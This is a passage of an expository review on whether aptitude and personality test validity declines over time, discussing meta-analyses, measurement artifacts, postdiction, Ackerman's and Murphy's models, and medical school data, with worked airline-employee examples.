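The second correction produces a decline of .06 where there was none. It treats real change as error, the same mistake that Austin, Humphreys and Hulin found in the 1985 reanalysis, but here the mistake exaggerates the decline instead of hiding it. The correction could still be right in studies where adjacent correlations rise because the measurements become more reliable. In that case, unreliability lowers the early validity coefficients more than the late ones, so the true decline is steeper than the observed one. A researcher with only the adjacent correlations can't tell whether they rose for this reason or because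 of real change.

The averages after correction need even more caution. For sequences corrected for both artifacts, Hulin and colleagues report a mean fall of .60, a median of .29, and a mean of .45 after dropping the two most extreme values, 1.21 and .10. These can't all be simple averages of the same 14 sequences, because removing 1.21 and .10 from 14 falls with a mean of .60 would leave a mean of .59. The researchers considered .45 the most representative figure, but the mismatch, which appears in the technical report that the US Air Force issued in January 1990, is a reason not to rely on it.

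A fall of 1.21 in validity is suspect, because the coefficient would have to go from something like .80 to −.41. It is more plausible that the corrections inflated the coefficients.

The corrected sequences were also unrepresentative, because none of the studies in which validity rose had reported the information needed for either correction. The fully corrected averages therefore describe only sequences in which validity was already falling before correction, and the jump from .15 to .60 is partly due to excluding the others. The uncorrected .15 is the better summary of this literature, even though it includes any effect of the artifacts.

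### What law school grades reveal about artifacts

In the law schools, the admission test lost validity but undergraduate grades did not. Hulin and colleagues argued that a fault in the shared criterion could not explain why undergraduate grades kept their validity. The same reasoning counts against an artifact as the cause of the test's decline.

Suppose law school grades had a reliability of .70 in the first year and only .45 in the third. The correlation of any predictor with those grades would shrink by a fifth (√(.45/.70) = .80). The test's validity would fall, and so would that of undergraduate grades, unless their relation to true performance strengthened by a quarter at the same time. That coincidence is unlikely to recur across more than 20 schools. The comparison doesn't rule out every artifact, since students with low test scores may have left more often, which would have narrowed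 the range of test scores more than the range of undergraduate grades.

The researchers found other exceptions less convincing. Three sequences showed rising correlations with scientists' output of papers and patents, but the researchers suspected that the criteria were contaminated. They thought another set of rising sequences, from a laboratory task, was hard to interpret because the sample was very small and validity fluctuated from trial to trial. These doubts are reasonable, but the same faults could have affected some of the 44 sequences that declined.

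### The 1992 critique

Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, questioned how much employers could learn about hiring from the meta-analysis. They objected that few of its studies were field studies that paired a selection test with a job criterion, and they considered the correlations between earlier and later performance of limited relevance. They also complained that restrictive inclusion rules had excluded a large body of data on validity at different intervals.

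Hulin and colleagues had described both laboratory and field studies as well represented. This can be compatible with the description above, because their sources included a field study in which no one took a selection test. It followed engineers over 20 years and used their salaries to predict their later salaries.

The point about field studies is the most damaging. People may go from novices to experts on a laboratory task in an afternoon, and that could change which abilities matter. An experienced ticket agent who moves to a new airline doesn't go through a comparable change. The meta-analysis shows that declines are common when people learn new tasks or go through training and education. It is much less certain how common they are among settled employees, and the average of .15 may not apply to them.

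The complaint about excluded data is harder to judge. The researchers required at least three coefficients to show a trend, so they excluded studies with only one from the first year and one from the fifth, even though such studies are clearly useful to employers. Studies that report a single coefficient are far more common. One could sort them by interval and compare the averages, but the studies with long intervals would also differ in their jobs, tests and workers. The three-point minimum excluded some useful evidence but allowed comparisons within the same group of people.

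*Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* cites a National Academy of Sciences panel's finding that the validity of mental ability does not decline over time, in reply to a concern that old validation studies no longer apply to modern workplaces. That concern is about different generations of workers, so the citation doesn't settle how long one worker's score stays useful.

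### Workers who leave

A study that follows the same people can still produce artifacts if some of them leave. Suppose the airline's test correlates .40 with sales in the first year, and the airline then dismisses the lowest-selling fifth of its agents. If the remaining agents' sales don't change, the standard deviation of sales falls to .76 of its earlier value, and the correlation falls to .32 by the formula for range restriction. If the airline also promotes the top tenth to management, the correlation among the remaining agents is .24.

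| Agents included | Standard deviation of sales, relative to all hired | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hired | 1.00 | .40 |
| After dismissing the bottom fifth | .76 | .32 |
| After also promoting the top tenth | .57 | .24 |

Validity falls by .16 in this example, about the average fall in the meta-analysis, even though no agent has changed, the work is the same and the sales records are as good as before. The fall would usually be smaller in practice, because sales vary from year to year, so the agents who sell least this year would not all have sold least next year.

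Departures can also raise the validity coefficient. If agents who score well on the test but sell badly are the most likely to leave, test scores will match sales more closely among those who remain than they did in the original group, and validity will seem to rise.

The airline can check for this artifact without a correction formula by recalculating first-year validity for only the agents who are still there in year 5. If their first-year coefficient was .24, a fifth-year coefficient of .24 shows no decay. If it was .40, something other than this artifact caused the fall. Correcting for changes in the spread of performance, as Hulin and colleagues did, can remove part of the effect, but only in studies that report the spread.

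This also matters to the airline's decision, because a selection test that screens out people who would have been dismissed is useful even when its scores correlate weakly with performance among those who stay.

### Records that hide a decline

Artifacts can also make validity look more stable than it is. Studies of college students have repeatedly found that aptitude tests predict grades less well in each successive year. But one study of a US military academy found steady validity and high correlations among the grades of all four years. Its authors thought a military institution might differ from civilian colleges. According to Peterson and colleagues, Humphreys called the result "puzzling" and suggested the study might have used cumulative grade averages, in which each year's figure includes all the earlier grades.

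To see how much difference this could make, suppose the test's correlation with true academic performance starts at .50 and falls by a fifth every year, and each year's grades have a reliability of .60.

| Year | Validity for that year's grades | Validity for the cumulative average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .39 | .39 |
| 2 | .31 | .41 |
| 3 | .25 | .40 |
| 4 | .20 | .38 |

The validity for separate years halves, but the validity for the cumulative average barely changes. The fourth-year average still contains the first year's grades, which the test predicted well, and averaging four years of grades removes much of the random error. An employer who compared test scores with total sales since hiring would see the same effect. Measuring decay therefore requires separate figures for each period.

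Course choices can also distort college grades. Students choose more of their courses as they advance, and an A may be harder to earn in one course than another. If the strongest students move into harshly graded courses, their averages will understate how well they perform. In *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018) examined course choices and changes in the spread of grades as possible explanations for falling validity. They had up to four years of high school test scores and four full years of college grades for the same students. They attributed much more of the decline to changes in what determines performance than to the age of the scores.

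### Later estimates by interval

Estimates of how much performance itself changes are better now than they were in 1990. Michael Sturman, Robin Cheramie and Luke Cashen pooled studies of job performance over time in *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005). They distinguished between test-retest reliability, which reflects how free the records are from random error, and stability, which is how well people keep their rank in true performance. The adjacent-trial correction had mixed the two.

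Reliability ranged from .83 for subjective measures, such as ratings, in simple jobs to .50 for objective measures, such as sales, in complex jobs. Stability over one year ranged from .85 to .67. If the .67 also applies to objective measures in complex jobs, such a measure would correlate at about .67 × .50, or .34, with the same measure a year later. Most of the gap between .34 and 1.00 comes from error, which would be just as large if the two measurements were a day apart, so an employer who saw only the .34 could greatly overestimate how much the workers' ranking had changed. Barrett's team therefore had good reason to worry about unreliability, but a one-year stability of .67 also indicates considerable real change.

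As the interval between measurements grew, the correlations fell toward values above zero. This weakens Henry and Hulin's argument from the simplex, because in a perfect simplex with a yearly correlation of .67, performance after ten years would correlate only .02 with performance at the start. The pattern fits better with the earlier description of performance as a stable part plus drift. It also means that long-term prediction is possible in principle, although a test that predicts only the drifting part would still lose its validity.

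Ratings add a further complication because agents often get a new supervisor. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* reports an average agreement of .52 between two supervisors who rate the same workers' overall performance. Ratings by the same supervisor agree more closely, so a worker's ratings will look less stable from one year to the next if the supervisor changes. Each year's ratings then contain a different supervisor's quirks, but neither set is related to the test, so the test's validity need not fall.

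The corrected validity also depends on which reliability estimate is used. With the .52, an observed validity of .30 becomes .42. With the .83 that Sturman and colleagues found for repeated ratings in simple jobs, it becomes only .33. If the observed validity stayed at .30 over time, correcting the early coefficient with one estimate and the late coefficient with the other would create an apparent change of .09.

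In *On the myth and the reality of the temporal validity degradation*, Reeve and Bonaccio (2011) reviewed long-term studies of general mental ability tests in education and at work. They found validity reasonably robust over time and thought that others had exaggerated how widespread the decline is. Where validity did fall, they attributed it mostly to changes in the criterion and in what performance requires, so they didn't dismiss every decline as an artifact. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"* likewise reports that researchers have largely come to agree that validities shift because the determinants of performance change.

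Reeve and Bonaccio do think an old score probably becomes less useful for decisions about a single person, although they call the evidence sparse. Individuals' scores can change a good deal even when the correlation over time is high. In the earlier example where ability correlated .90 over five years, validity fell only from .30 to .27, which an employer hiring hundreds of people would hardly notice. But suppose the scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Among people whose true ability was 115 at the first date, about a third would be below 107 or above 120 at the second. A psychologist deciding whether one of them qualifies for a program with a cutoff of 110 would have good reason to test that person again.

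## Whether the people change or the work changes

Whether retesting people would restore a test's validity depends on whether the people have changed or the work has. The psychologists K. M. Alvares and Charles Hulin compared these two explanations of falling validity in 1972.

The changing-work explanation came from Edwin Fleishman, who studied people as they practised keeping a stylus on a rotating target. He argued that the mix of abilities a task requires changes as people get better at it, so a test of the abilities beginners need predicts expert performance less well. Alvares and Hulin were among several critics who found flaws in his evidence. They set out an alternative in which the task requires the same abilities throughout, but people's levels of those abilities change as they learn, some more than others. In the equation given earlier, w, the weight of the attribute in performance,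 falls under Fleishman's explanation, while s, the attribute's stability, falls under the alternative.

### What a late test can reveal

A test given only before people start work can't show whether the people or the work changed, because in either case it would predict late performance poorly. Researchers therefore give the test again at the end and compare those scores with performance on every earlier occasion, a method called postdiction. If only the people change, the late scores should correlate with late performance about as strongly as the early scores did with early performance, and only weakly with early performance.

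Suppose the airline tests its agents at hiring and again three years later, and compares both sets of scores with first-year and third-year sales.

| What changes | Early test, early sales | Early test, late sales | Late test, early sales | Late test, late sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (s = .70) | .40 | .28 | .28 | .40 |
| Work (w falls by 30%) | .40 | .28 | .40 | .28 |
| Both (s = .85, w falls by 18%) | .40 | .28 | .34 | .33 |

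An ordinary predictive study yields only the first two columns, which are the same in every row. With all four correlations, the airline can calculate s:

s² = (early test, late sales × late test, early sales) / (early test, early sales × late test, late sales)

The accuracy of each test, the weight of the attribute and the reliability of the records each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. In the bottom row, the result is (.28 × .34) / (.40 × .33), or .72, and its square root is .85.

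The calculation isolates changes in people, but it can't distinguish changed work from worse records, since either would lower both correlations with late sales. It also assumes that performance doesn't affect the attribute. If agents who sell well in their first year get the most interesting callers, and talking to them improves the agents' verbal reasoning, late test scores will correlate unusually well with early sales, and the airline will underestimate how much people have changed.

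### Pilots and a tracking task

Alvares and Hulin (1973) applied this reasoning to student pilots during 15 weeks of flight training. Dunham (1974) studied a laboratory tracking task that people learned in an hour or two. Hulin and colleagues describe similar results from both. In Dunham's study, ability tests given after training correlated more strongly with performance on the final trial than tests given before training did, but less strongly than the earlier tests had correlated with performance on the first trial.

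Dunham concluded that people's abilities had changed, that this couldn't account for the whole decline, and that there was no evidence that the work had changed. The last conclusion doesn't follow from this pattern. When both the people and the work change, as in the bottom row of the table, a late test predicts final performance better than the early test does but falls short of the original validity. Less reliable scores on the final trial could also produce the shortfall.

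The evidence that people change isn't conclusive either. Scores may simply measure ability more accurately the second time people take a test, as Peterson and colleagues suggested for the military's aptitude battery. If so, the late scores should also correlate better than the early scores with performance on the first trial, so a full comparison needs those correlations too.

### Humphreys's college studies

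College records allow a similar comparison over years instead of hours. Many American students take an aptitude test before they enroll and a similar one, the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), in their final year. In 1973 Lloyd Humphreys and T. Taber compared final-year GRE scores with grades from all eight semesters of college. The scores correlated most strongly with first-year grades, and the correlations fell toward the final year, much as they do for tests taken before college. If the students had changed but the work had not, the scores should have correlated most strongly with the most recent grades.

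*Predictions of Academic Performance in Graduate and Professional School* (Lin and Humphreys, 1977) repeated the finding with graduate students in mathematics, physics and chemistry from dozens of colleges, using grades calculated separately for each year. *SAT Score Relationships with College GPA* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks the SAT's predictive validity through the fourth year using cumulative averages, which can hide a decline.

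Lin and Humphreys also found that the GRE scores predicted first-year graduate grades better than second-year or third-year ones. The scores probably also correlated more strongly with first-year graduate grades than with final-year college grades, which students were earning when they took the test. Validity would then have fallen during college, recovered at the start of graduate school and fallen again. The passage of time alone couldn't explain the recovery. Lin and Humphreys suggested that the first year in a new place is an intellectual challenge, and that students then learn to adapt to the system. Part of the recovery may be an artifact, though, because the college grades came from dozens of colleges with different standards, which would weaken their correlation with any test.

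An unpublished study of several law schools by Carlson and Werts, which Lin and Humphreys cite, avoids that problem. The law school admission test correlated about as strongly with bar examination results as with first-year grades, and less strongly with third-year grades. Graduates take the bar examination after their third year, so the test predicted the later of these two outcomes better. The admission test and the bar examination may share a format, which would raise the correlation between them, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the students' abilities had drifted away from their scores.

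Peterson and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Angoff and Johnson, who found a correlation of .86 between SAT and GRE scores about four years apart, for both verbal and mathematical reasoning. Even if changes in ability, rather than measurement error, caused the whole gap between .86 and 1, they would lower a validity of .50 only to .43. Peterson and colleagues concluded that academic performance was changing, not these broad aptitudes.

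Humphreys at first argued, in 1968, that people were changing, a claim that Lin and Humphreys later called "glib". He then supposed that broad abilities remain stable while students acquire narrower skills in their subjects. Some evidence supported this, since the GRE's subject tests matched the first three years of college grades about equally well. But if students were steadily accumulating specialized knowledge, the most recent college grades should have best predicted graduate grades in science, and should have had no such advantage in law, where students were starting a new subject. Lin and Humphreys found instead that all four years of college grades predicted science graduates' later grades about equally, while law students' final-year grades predicted best. They wondered whether teaching methods mattered more than subject matter, since law courses resemble college courses more than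 laboratory training does.

Course choice complicates all these studies. *Individual Differences in Course Choice Result in Underestimation of the Validity of College Admissions Systems* uses more than 5 million grades from 167,816 students. SAT scores and high school grades explained 30 to 40% less of the variance in grade averages than in individual course grades, so the correlation was about 16 to 23% lower. This reduction was already present in first-year averages, so course choice could make validity fall over time only if its effect were larger in later years.

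### Separating the age of a score from the timing of the criterion

When researchers test people once and then follow them, the scores get older at the same rate as the people gain experience. The college studies avoided this problem by using a second test, but students took it after earning most of the grades, so good grades could have influenced the scores. Dahlke and colleagues had a better design because their students took the repeated tests in consecutive years of high school, before earning any of the grades that the scores were used to predict.

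Suppose, as an invented example, that a test score loses 2% of its validity for each year it ages, and that each additional year of college separately reduces validity by 8% because grades come to depend on other things.

| | First-year grades | Fourth-year grades |
|---|---|---|
| Test taken in the last year of high school | .50 | .37 |
| Test taken three years earlier | .47 | .34 |

Within a column, the grades are the same and only the age of the score differs. Validity is .03 lower when the score is three years older. Moving across a row keeps the same score but uses grades from three years later, and validity falls by .13. Most of that loss would remain if the students took the test again, though someone with only the top row might blame all of it on old scores.

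Dahlke and colleagues found this kind of imbalance. With the grades held constant, the age of the scores was only modestly related to validity.

The comparison down a column measures how much students changed in high school, while the drop across a row still includes any changes during college. But broad abilities usually become more stable with age. If three years of aging barely weakened prediction when the students were 15, three more years should barely weaken it when they were 18, so the rest of the decline must mostly come from changes in the grades and what it takes to earn them. The design doesn't identify what that is, but motivation, study habits and adapting to college are all possibilities. For a college that wants to predict fourth-year grades better, measuring some of these would be more promising than giving the same aptitude test again.

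This is the best evidence on the question for aptitude tests, and it favors the explanation that the work changes over the explanation that the people do. But it comes from students, and an experienced ticket agent's work may change less between the first and fourth years than a student's does.

### How stable abilities are

*The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 1,288 correlations between repeated tests from 205 studies, with 87,408 participants. For people aged 20 who took a test again five years later, the average correlation was .76. Stability was low in preschool children, rose quickly during childhood and remained high from late adolescence to late adulthood.

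Measurement error in both tests lowers the .76 correlation. If the tests had a reliability of .90, the underlying abilities would correlate .84 (.76 / .90), and a validity of .30 would fall to .25 over the five years if nothing else changed. The loss isn't trivial, but an employer would struggle to detect it in one study.

Stability fell as the interval grew, but the decline flattened after about five years. This counts against Hulin and colleagues' argument that old ability scores eventually become almost worthless. If abilities followed a perfect simplex and correlated .84 over each five-year interval, tests with a reliability of .90 would correlate only about .12 after 59 years. But the Scottish Mental Surveys, which Breit and colleagues cite, tested children at age 11 and found a correlation of .67 after 59 years and .54 after 79 years. Broad cognitive abilities therefore have a large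 stable part that a pure simplex leaves out.

Other attributes may be less stable. Peterson and colleagues thought changes in people more plausibly explained validity differences for personality measures than for cognitive tests. They also cited an informal estimate that a third of the change in vocational interests between ages 15 and 25 happens by 16, and another third by 18. An interest inventory from early high school could therefore go out of date while a reasoning score from the same day remained useful.

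Much of the difference between Dunham's results and Humphreys's probably comes from how narrow the measured attributes were. People learning a tracking task practise the skills that the tests measure, so their ranking on those skills can change within an afternoon. Students' ranking on verbal reasoning apparently changes little over four years of college. The airline should expect an applicant's score on an hour of trial phone sales to go out of date faster than a verbal reasoning score, because the job trains people to sell by phone.

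### Competition within a selected group

Humphreys suggested a third explanation to Hulin and colleagues. People who work or study together know roughly how well the others are doing. Those well below the group's average may try harder, while those well above it may ease off. Performance then moves toward the average, and the test's validity within the group falls even if neither people's abilities nor the work has changed.

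Competition lowers the correlation between test scores and sales only if it shrinks the differences due to ability more than it shrinks other differences. If every agent's distance from the average halved, the correlation would stay the same. Suppose ability produces differences in sales with a standard deviation of 3 tickets per shift, and luck and everything else produce differences with a standard deviation of 4. Ability then correlates .60 with sales. If changes in effort halve the differences due to ability but leave the rest unchanged, that correlation falls to .35. The validity of a test that correlates .50 with ability would fall from .30 to .18.

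The test could still be worth as much to the airline as before. Suppose agents hired with it average 26 tickets per shift, and agents hired without it would average 24. If the selected agents converge on 26, the airline still sells 2 extra tickets per agent per shift, even if the scores now rank those agents poorly. If instead the people or the work changed, the advantage over unselected agents would fade along with the correlation.

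To find out which is happening, the airline would need to hire some agents without regard to their scores and put them in a separate office, so that each group competed only with itself. Few employers would want to do this, but if validity fell in both offices while the 2-ticket gap remained, competition would be the likely cause.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Hulin and colleagues found competition an appealing explanation for pilot trainees, law students and employees, but not for laboratory studies, where participants hardly interact and validity fell anyway. Competition also fits the law school results poorly. It should have weakened both undergraduate grades and the admission test as predictors, yet the validity of grades held steady. But it could help explain why the GRE's validity seemed to recover at the start of graduate school, when students don't yet know where they stand.

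### Change across decades

Under the "work changes" explanation, an agent's work may change with experience, or the job may change for everyone in a particular year. A study that follows one group of employees can't separate these two effects, because tenure and calendar time increase together.

Suppose validity for agents hired in 2015 falls from .30 in their first year to .22 in 2019. The airline could check first-year validity for the agents it hired in 2019. If it is .30, the decline probably has to do with length of service. If it is .22, something has probably changed for new and experienced agents alike. For example, a website may have taken over the talkative customers. The comparison works only if the airline attracted and chose similar people in both years.

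Estimates of how well general cognitive ability predicts job performance have fallen over the years. Schmidt and Hunter's standard figure in 1998 was .51, and conference slides by IPAC (2018), an association for personnel assessment, also list an estimate of .66 from 2006. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds a mean observed validity of .16, or .22 after corrections.

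Most of the difference between .51 and .22 comes from Sackett and colleagues' revised corrections, which lowered the twentieth-century estimate from .51 to .31. The remaining .09 is the difference between the two centuries. Validity also varies between settings within this century, with a standard deviation of .11 after corrections, so an employer's own circumstances could easily matter more than the era.

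The corrections have so much influence because the observed correlations are small. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites observed validities of .23 in predictive studies and .21 in concurrent ones, from a 1980 analysis of clerical jobs. If .22 is typical, correcting for a criterion reliability of .60 raises it to .28. If employees' scores were also only .67 as spread out as those of the relevant applicants, as the older work assumed, correcting for that would raise validity to .40. Without this second correction, the old and new figures look much closer.

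Cucina and Hayes defend the larger correction. The older studies used a test battery that state unemployment offices gave to job seekers for career guidance. For that purpose, they argue, the applicant pool was the national workforce, which has a wide spread of ability. Their argument is reasonable for a counselor helping someone choose among many occupations, but less relevant to an airline choosing among people who have already applied to sell tickets. Cucina and Hayes accept that validity may be lower in such settings when supervisors' ratings are the criterion.

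They also argue that the similar validities of predictive and concurrent studies (.23 and .21) imply similar range restriction. But the validities would also be similar if neither kind of study had much restriction, so the comparison can't justify a large correction in both.

Their case against relying on supervisors' ratings is stronger. In one set of older studies, mental ability correlated .49 with hands-on tests of job performance and .27 with ratings, after correction for unreliability in the criterion. The gap was even wider in a US Army project, where validity after correction for range restriction was .65 for general soldiering tasks and .15 for a factor based on ratings. An employer who mainly wants technical proficiency could therefore badly underestimate a reasoning test by checking it against ratings. But this doesn't by itself explain a decline between centuries, unless newer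 studies use ratings more than older ones did or supervisors now rate different things.

Cucina and Hayes find any historical decline paradoxical, because jobs have become more complex and cognitive tests usually predict performance better in complex jobs. Griebie and colleagues suggest that employers now define good performance more broadly, which could explain a decline. Both could be right. Reasoning may matter as much as ever for an agent's technical tasks but less for a supervisor's overall rating, which also covers teamwork. Researchers could check by comparing how well cognitive tests predicted hands-on test scores in the same occupations in both periods. If validity held steady for hands-on tests but fell for ratings, employers' idea of a good worker would have changed more than the tasks had.

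## Tests whose validity holds or rises with experience

When a job changes, some attributes may matter less to performance and others more. If an attribute's weight (w in the equation given earlier) grows, a test of it can keep or even gain validity as the scores get older. In the 1990 meta-analysis, validity did not decline in 10 of the 54 prediction sequences, and psychologists have several ideas about which tests and jobs should produce such exceptions.

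### Ackerman's three phases of learning

Ackerman, who disputed Henry and Hulin's use of the simplex, had his own theory of why validity changes. He took an older description of how people learn a skill, by the psychologist Paul Fitts and others, and matched each of its three phases to an ability. In the first phase, beginners work out what the task requires, slowly and with many mistakes. In the second, they practise the steps until these become quick. By the third, they can do the task well while attending to something else.

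| Phase | What the learner does | Ability that matters most | How its correlation with performance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Learns the rules and tries out strategies | General ability, such as reasoning | Starts high, then falls |
| Associative | Turns the steps into a fast routine | Perceptual speed, such as finding every letter *a* in a list of words | Rises, then falls |
| Autonomous | Repeats a routine that needs little attention | Psychomotor ability, such as tapping quickly | Starts low, then rises |

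The theory is a version of Fleishman's changing-work explanation, but Ackerman rejected Fleishman's claim that a new, task-specific ability emerges late in practice. When Ackerman reanalyzed Fleishman's data with newer methods, they did not support that claim.

The pattern in the table applies only to consistent tasks, in which the same situation always calls for the same response. An airline agent who types airport codes can learn each code once and eventually type it without thinking. An agent who rebooks passengers after cancelled flights has a different problem to solve on each call. On an inconsistent task like this, people can't develop an automatic routine, so they stay in the cognitive phase, and general ability should keep predicting their performance as well as it did at first.

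Most jobs mix consistent and inconsistent tasks. Ackerman expected the consistent parts to become automatic while the inconsistent parts continued to require attention and limit overall performance. A reasoning test should therefore lose validity as airline agents gain experience if they mainly enter data, but much less if they mainly solve passengers' problems.

### Two air-traffic simulations

Ackerman and the psychologist Ruth Kanfer built a simplified air-traffic control game to study these changes. Players accept planes from a queue, move them down through holding positions and land them on one of four runways. Six fixed rules determine which moves are legal. For example, a 747 may never use a short runway, but a propeller plane always may. The weather changes about twice a minute, but the same weather always permits the same landings, so the task is largely consistent.

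*Ability/Motivation Interactions in Complex Skill* (Kanfer and Ackerman, 1988) describes 316 US Air Force trainees who played ten 10-minute rounds of a plane-landing game several months after taking the military's aptitude battery. In the first round, general ability correlated .45 with the number of planes landed in one group and .49 in another. The correlations then fell with practice, as the theory predicts.

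The trainees' average scores show more clearly what this decline would mean to an employer. In the second round, the higher-ability half landed 23.5 planes on average and the lower-ability half landed 16.8. By the tenth round, the averages were 40.0 and 36.6. Both halves improved, but the gap between them shrank from 6.7 planes to 3.4.

One group also received a difficult target score for rounds two to four, while the other was told only to do its best. In the round when the target began, the correlation between general ability and performance dropped from .49 to .31 in the group with the target and from .45 to .42 in the other group. The correlation in the target group stayed lower after the target ended. In another experiment, the correlation showed the same gradual decline among trainees who received a target only from the fifth round as among those who never had one. An employer who changes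 the incentives for new staff could therefore change a test's validity within minutes, long before experience has had much effect.

In a smaller study, Ackerman had 65 students play the same game for three hours and measured how quickly they reacted to changes in the wind. Their average reaction time fell from 16.2 seconds to 5.1, and the spread between students shrank by 77%. Reaction time's correlation with reasoning fell, its correlation with perceptual speed rose and then fell, and its correlation with psychomotor speed rose.

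Ackerman predicted these three trends, but the evidence for them varies. In *Ackerman (1988)*, a critical summary of eight of the experiments, Hambrick (1998) points out that neither the reasoning trend nor the perceptual-speed trend was statistically significant in the students' air-traffic game. Across the eight, the decline for general ability appeared repeatedly, but the trend for perceptual speed was significant in only three, and not always in the predicted form.

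Some of those tests had little chance of reaching significance. In one experiment, a curve fitted to six correlations explained 88% of their variance but was still not significant. A curve that flexible would explain, on average, 60% of the variance in six random numbers, so neither the good fit nor the lack of significance is very informative. The trainees' results are stronger evidence that general ability loses influence, because they come from a much larger group and the narrowing of the gap was highly significant. The rise and fall of perceptual speed remains the least well-supported part of the theory.

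The second simulation, TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control), is closer to a real controller's work. Players guide arriving and departing planes and monitor others that are passing through. Arrivals are especially hard because players must judge exactly when to change a plane's heading and altitude. Ackerman expected general ability to keep predicting overall performance on this mixture of consistent and inconsistent tasks, and it did. Hambrick (1998) reports that in *Ackerman (1992)*, the correlation between performance and a composite measure of general ability was stable across practice, while the correlations for reasoning and spatial ability rose.

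The separate parts of the game fit the theory less well. As Ackerman predicted, general ability became less important for requesting information about planes, a consistent task with few mental demands. But the correlation with reasoning rose on other parts that should have become more automatic. Hambrick notes that the players had not yet stopped improving, so a decline might have come later. That is possible, but unless researchers say in advance how much practice is enough, the theory is hard to test, because a missing decline can always be attributed to too little practice.

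Perceptual speed also predicted performance in TRACON outside the middle phase, where it was expected to matter most. Ackerman (1999), in *Psychomotor and Perceptual Speed Abilities and Skilled Performance*, reports that tests of dial reading and compass headings were among the best predictors throughout practice, particularly at higher levels of skill. He saw the same pattern in the US aviation authority's studies of real controllers, who typically train for nearly three years before becoming fully proficient. An employer that tried out these tests only on trainees would underestimate how well the tests predict the work of experienced controllers.

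### Sewing-machine operators

In 1990, Diane Deadrick and Robert Madigan published a study of the weekly output of 509 sewing-machine operators. As in the simplex tables, the correlation between two weeks' output fell as the weeks got further apart. But the validities of the study's three predictors changed in different directions.

| Predictor | Validity as the operators gained experience |
|---|---|
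| Cognitive ability | Rose |
| Psychomotor ability | Held steady |
| Prior experience | Fell |

As the earlier algebra allows, performance here drifted away from its starting point while some tests kept predicting it or predicted it better. Less reliable output records can't explain the opposite trends, for the same reason as with the law school grades.

The validity of prior experience falls because operators who have sewn before lose their early lead as newcomers learn the skills that experienced operators already had. In the simplex equation, prior experience is related to starting performance but has little to do with later gains. Cognitive ability may be related to those gains, if operators who reason well learn more from each week's work.

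The rise in validity for cognitive ability fits poorly with Ackerman's theory, which predicts that on a consistent task, general ability matters less with practice and psychomotor ability matters more. Sewing the same seam hundreds of times a day looks like a consistent task. The theory could accommodate the result if the operators often switched to new garments, because the work would then have been less consistent than it looks. But researchers would then have to measure consistency for each job, because they couldn't safely infer it from the job's title.

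Output in a sewing factory is easy to count. In many jobs, researchers have to rely on supervisors' ratings, so a rise in validity might reflect supervisors gradually learning who is good. That explanation is much less plausible when output is counted.

### New work and routine work

Ackerman's learners move through the phases of one task, but employees may have to start learning again whenever the job changes. The psychologist Kevin Murphy based an alternative model on this idea in *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* (1989). In his model, cognitive ability is critical during transition stages, when people learn new tasks or take on unfamiliar functions, and matters less during maintenance stages, when they do familiar work they have learned well.

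The model also implies that a test of conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, organized and hardworking, should predict performance better in maintenance than in transition. Once work is familiar, most people can do it adequately, so differences in performance should depend more on whether they keep making the effort.

Suppose the airline's reasoning test has a validity of .40 among agents in transition and .20 among those in maintenance, while a conscientiousness test has validities of .10 and .25. Every agent is in transition in year 1, and again in year 4, when the airline replaces its booking system and they all have to learn the new one. In the other years, a quarter are in transition at any time because they have changed teams or routes. If average performance and the spread of scores are the same in both stages, the airline will observe the following validities.

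| Year | Agents in transition | Reasoning test | Conscientiousness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | .40 | .10 |
| 2 | 25% | .25 | .21 |
| 3 | 25% | .25 | .21 |
| 4 | 100% | .40 | .10 |
| 5 | 25% | .25 | .21 |

The reasoning test loses validity after the first year and regains it in the fourth, even though the agents' abilities do not change. An airline would find decay if it compared only years 1 and 5, but no change if it compared only years 1 and 4. The GRE's apparent recovery at the start of graduate school fits the same pattern.

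Between years 2 and 3, validity is steady even though individual agents are moving in and out of transition. A study of settled employees could therefore find that validity doesn't depend on years of service and still be consistent with Murphy's model. This makes the model useful for reconciling conflicting results, but also hard to refute. To test it, researchers need to identify transitions from events such as a promotion or a new booking system before looking at the validity coefficients, because no result could contradict the model if they labeled any period of high validity a transition.

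Murphy proposed his model as an alternative to one that Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge published in 1986, in which ability is the most important cause of job performance and has a stable relationship with it. Ability matters to newcomers in both models, but the models differ on what happens once the work is familiar. An airline would get the most direct evidence by following the same agents through a change of booking system and checking whether the reasoning test's validity rises and then falls again.

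### Conscientiousness in medical school

In *Personality scale validities increase throughout medical school*, Lievens, Ones and Dilchert (2009) followed everyone who started medical school in one European country in 1997. The validity of conscientiousness for predicting grades rose from .18 in the first year to .45 in the seventh. Extraversion and openness to experience gave students no clear advantage early on but also became better predictors later.

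Over the same period, the number of students in the data fell from 627 to 306. If the half with the lowest grades had left and nothing else had changed, the correlation of .18 would have fallen to about .11. Attrition could have raised the correlation if careful students who did badly were especially likely to leave, but they would have to make up a large share of those who left to raise it from .18 to .45. Calculating the first-year validity for only the 306 who remained would show how much of the rise came from attrition.

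More reliable grades are also unlikely to explain the rise. Reliability would have to grow more than sixfold to raise the validity from .18 to .45 by itself, which is impossible if first-year grades had a reliability above .16. The stability of the students' personalities can't explain the rise either, because any change in personality after the test would make the old scores less accurate.

This leaves the work itself, which changes a great deal during medical school. Lievens and colleagues point to the growing share of applied practice in the curriculum. A first-year student can get good grades by doing well in examinations, while a seventh-year student also has to deal with patients and colleagues. Conscientiousness may matter more when forgetting to follow up a test result causes trouble for other people, and extraversion may help a student talk to patients.

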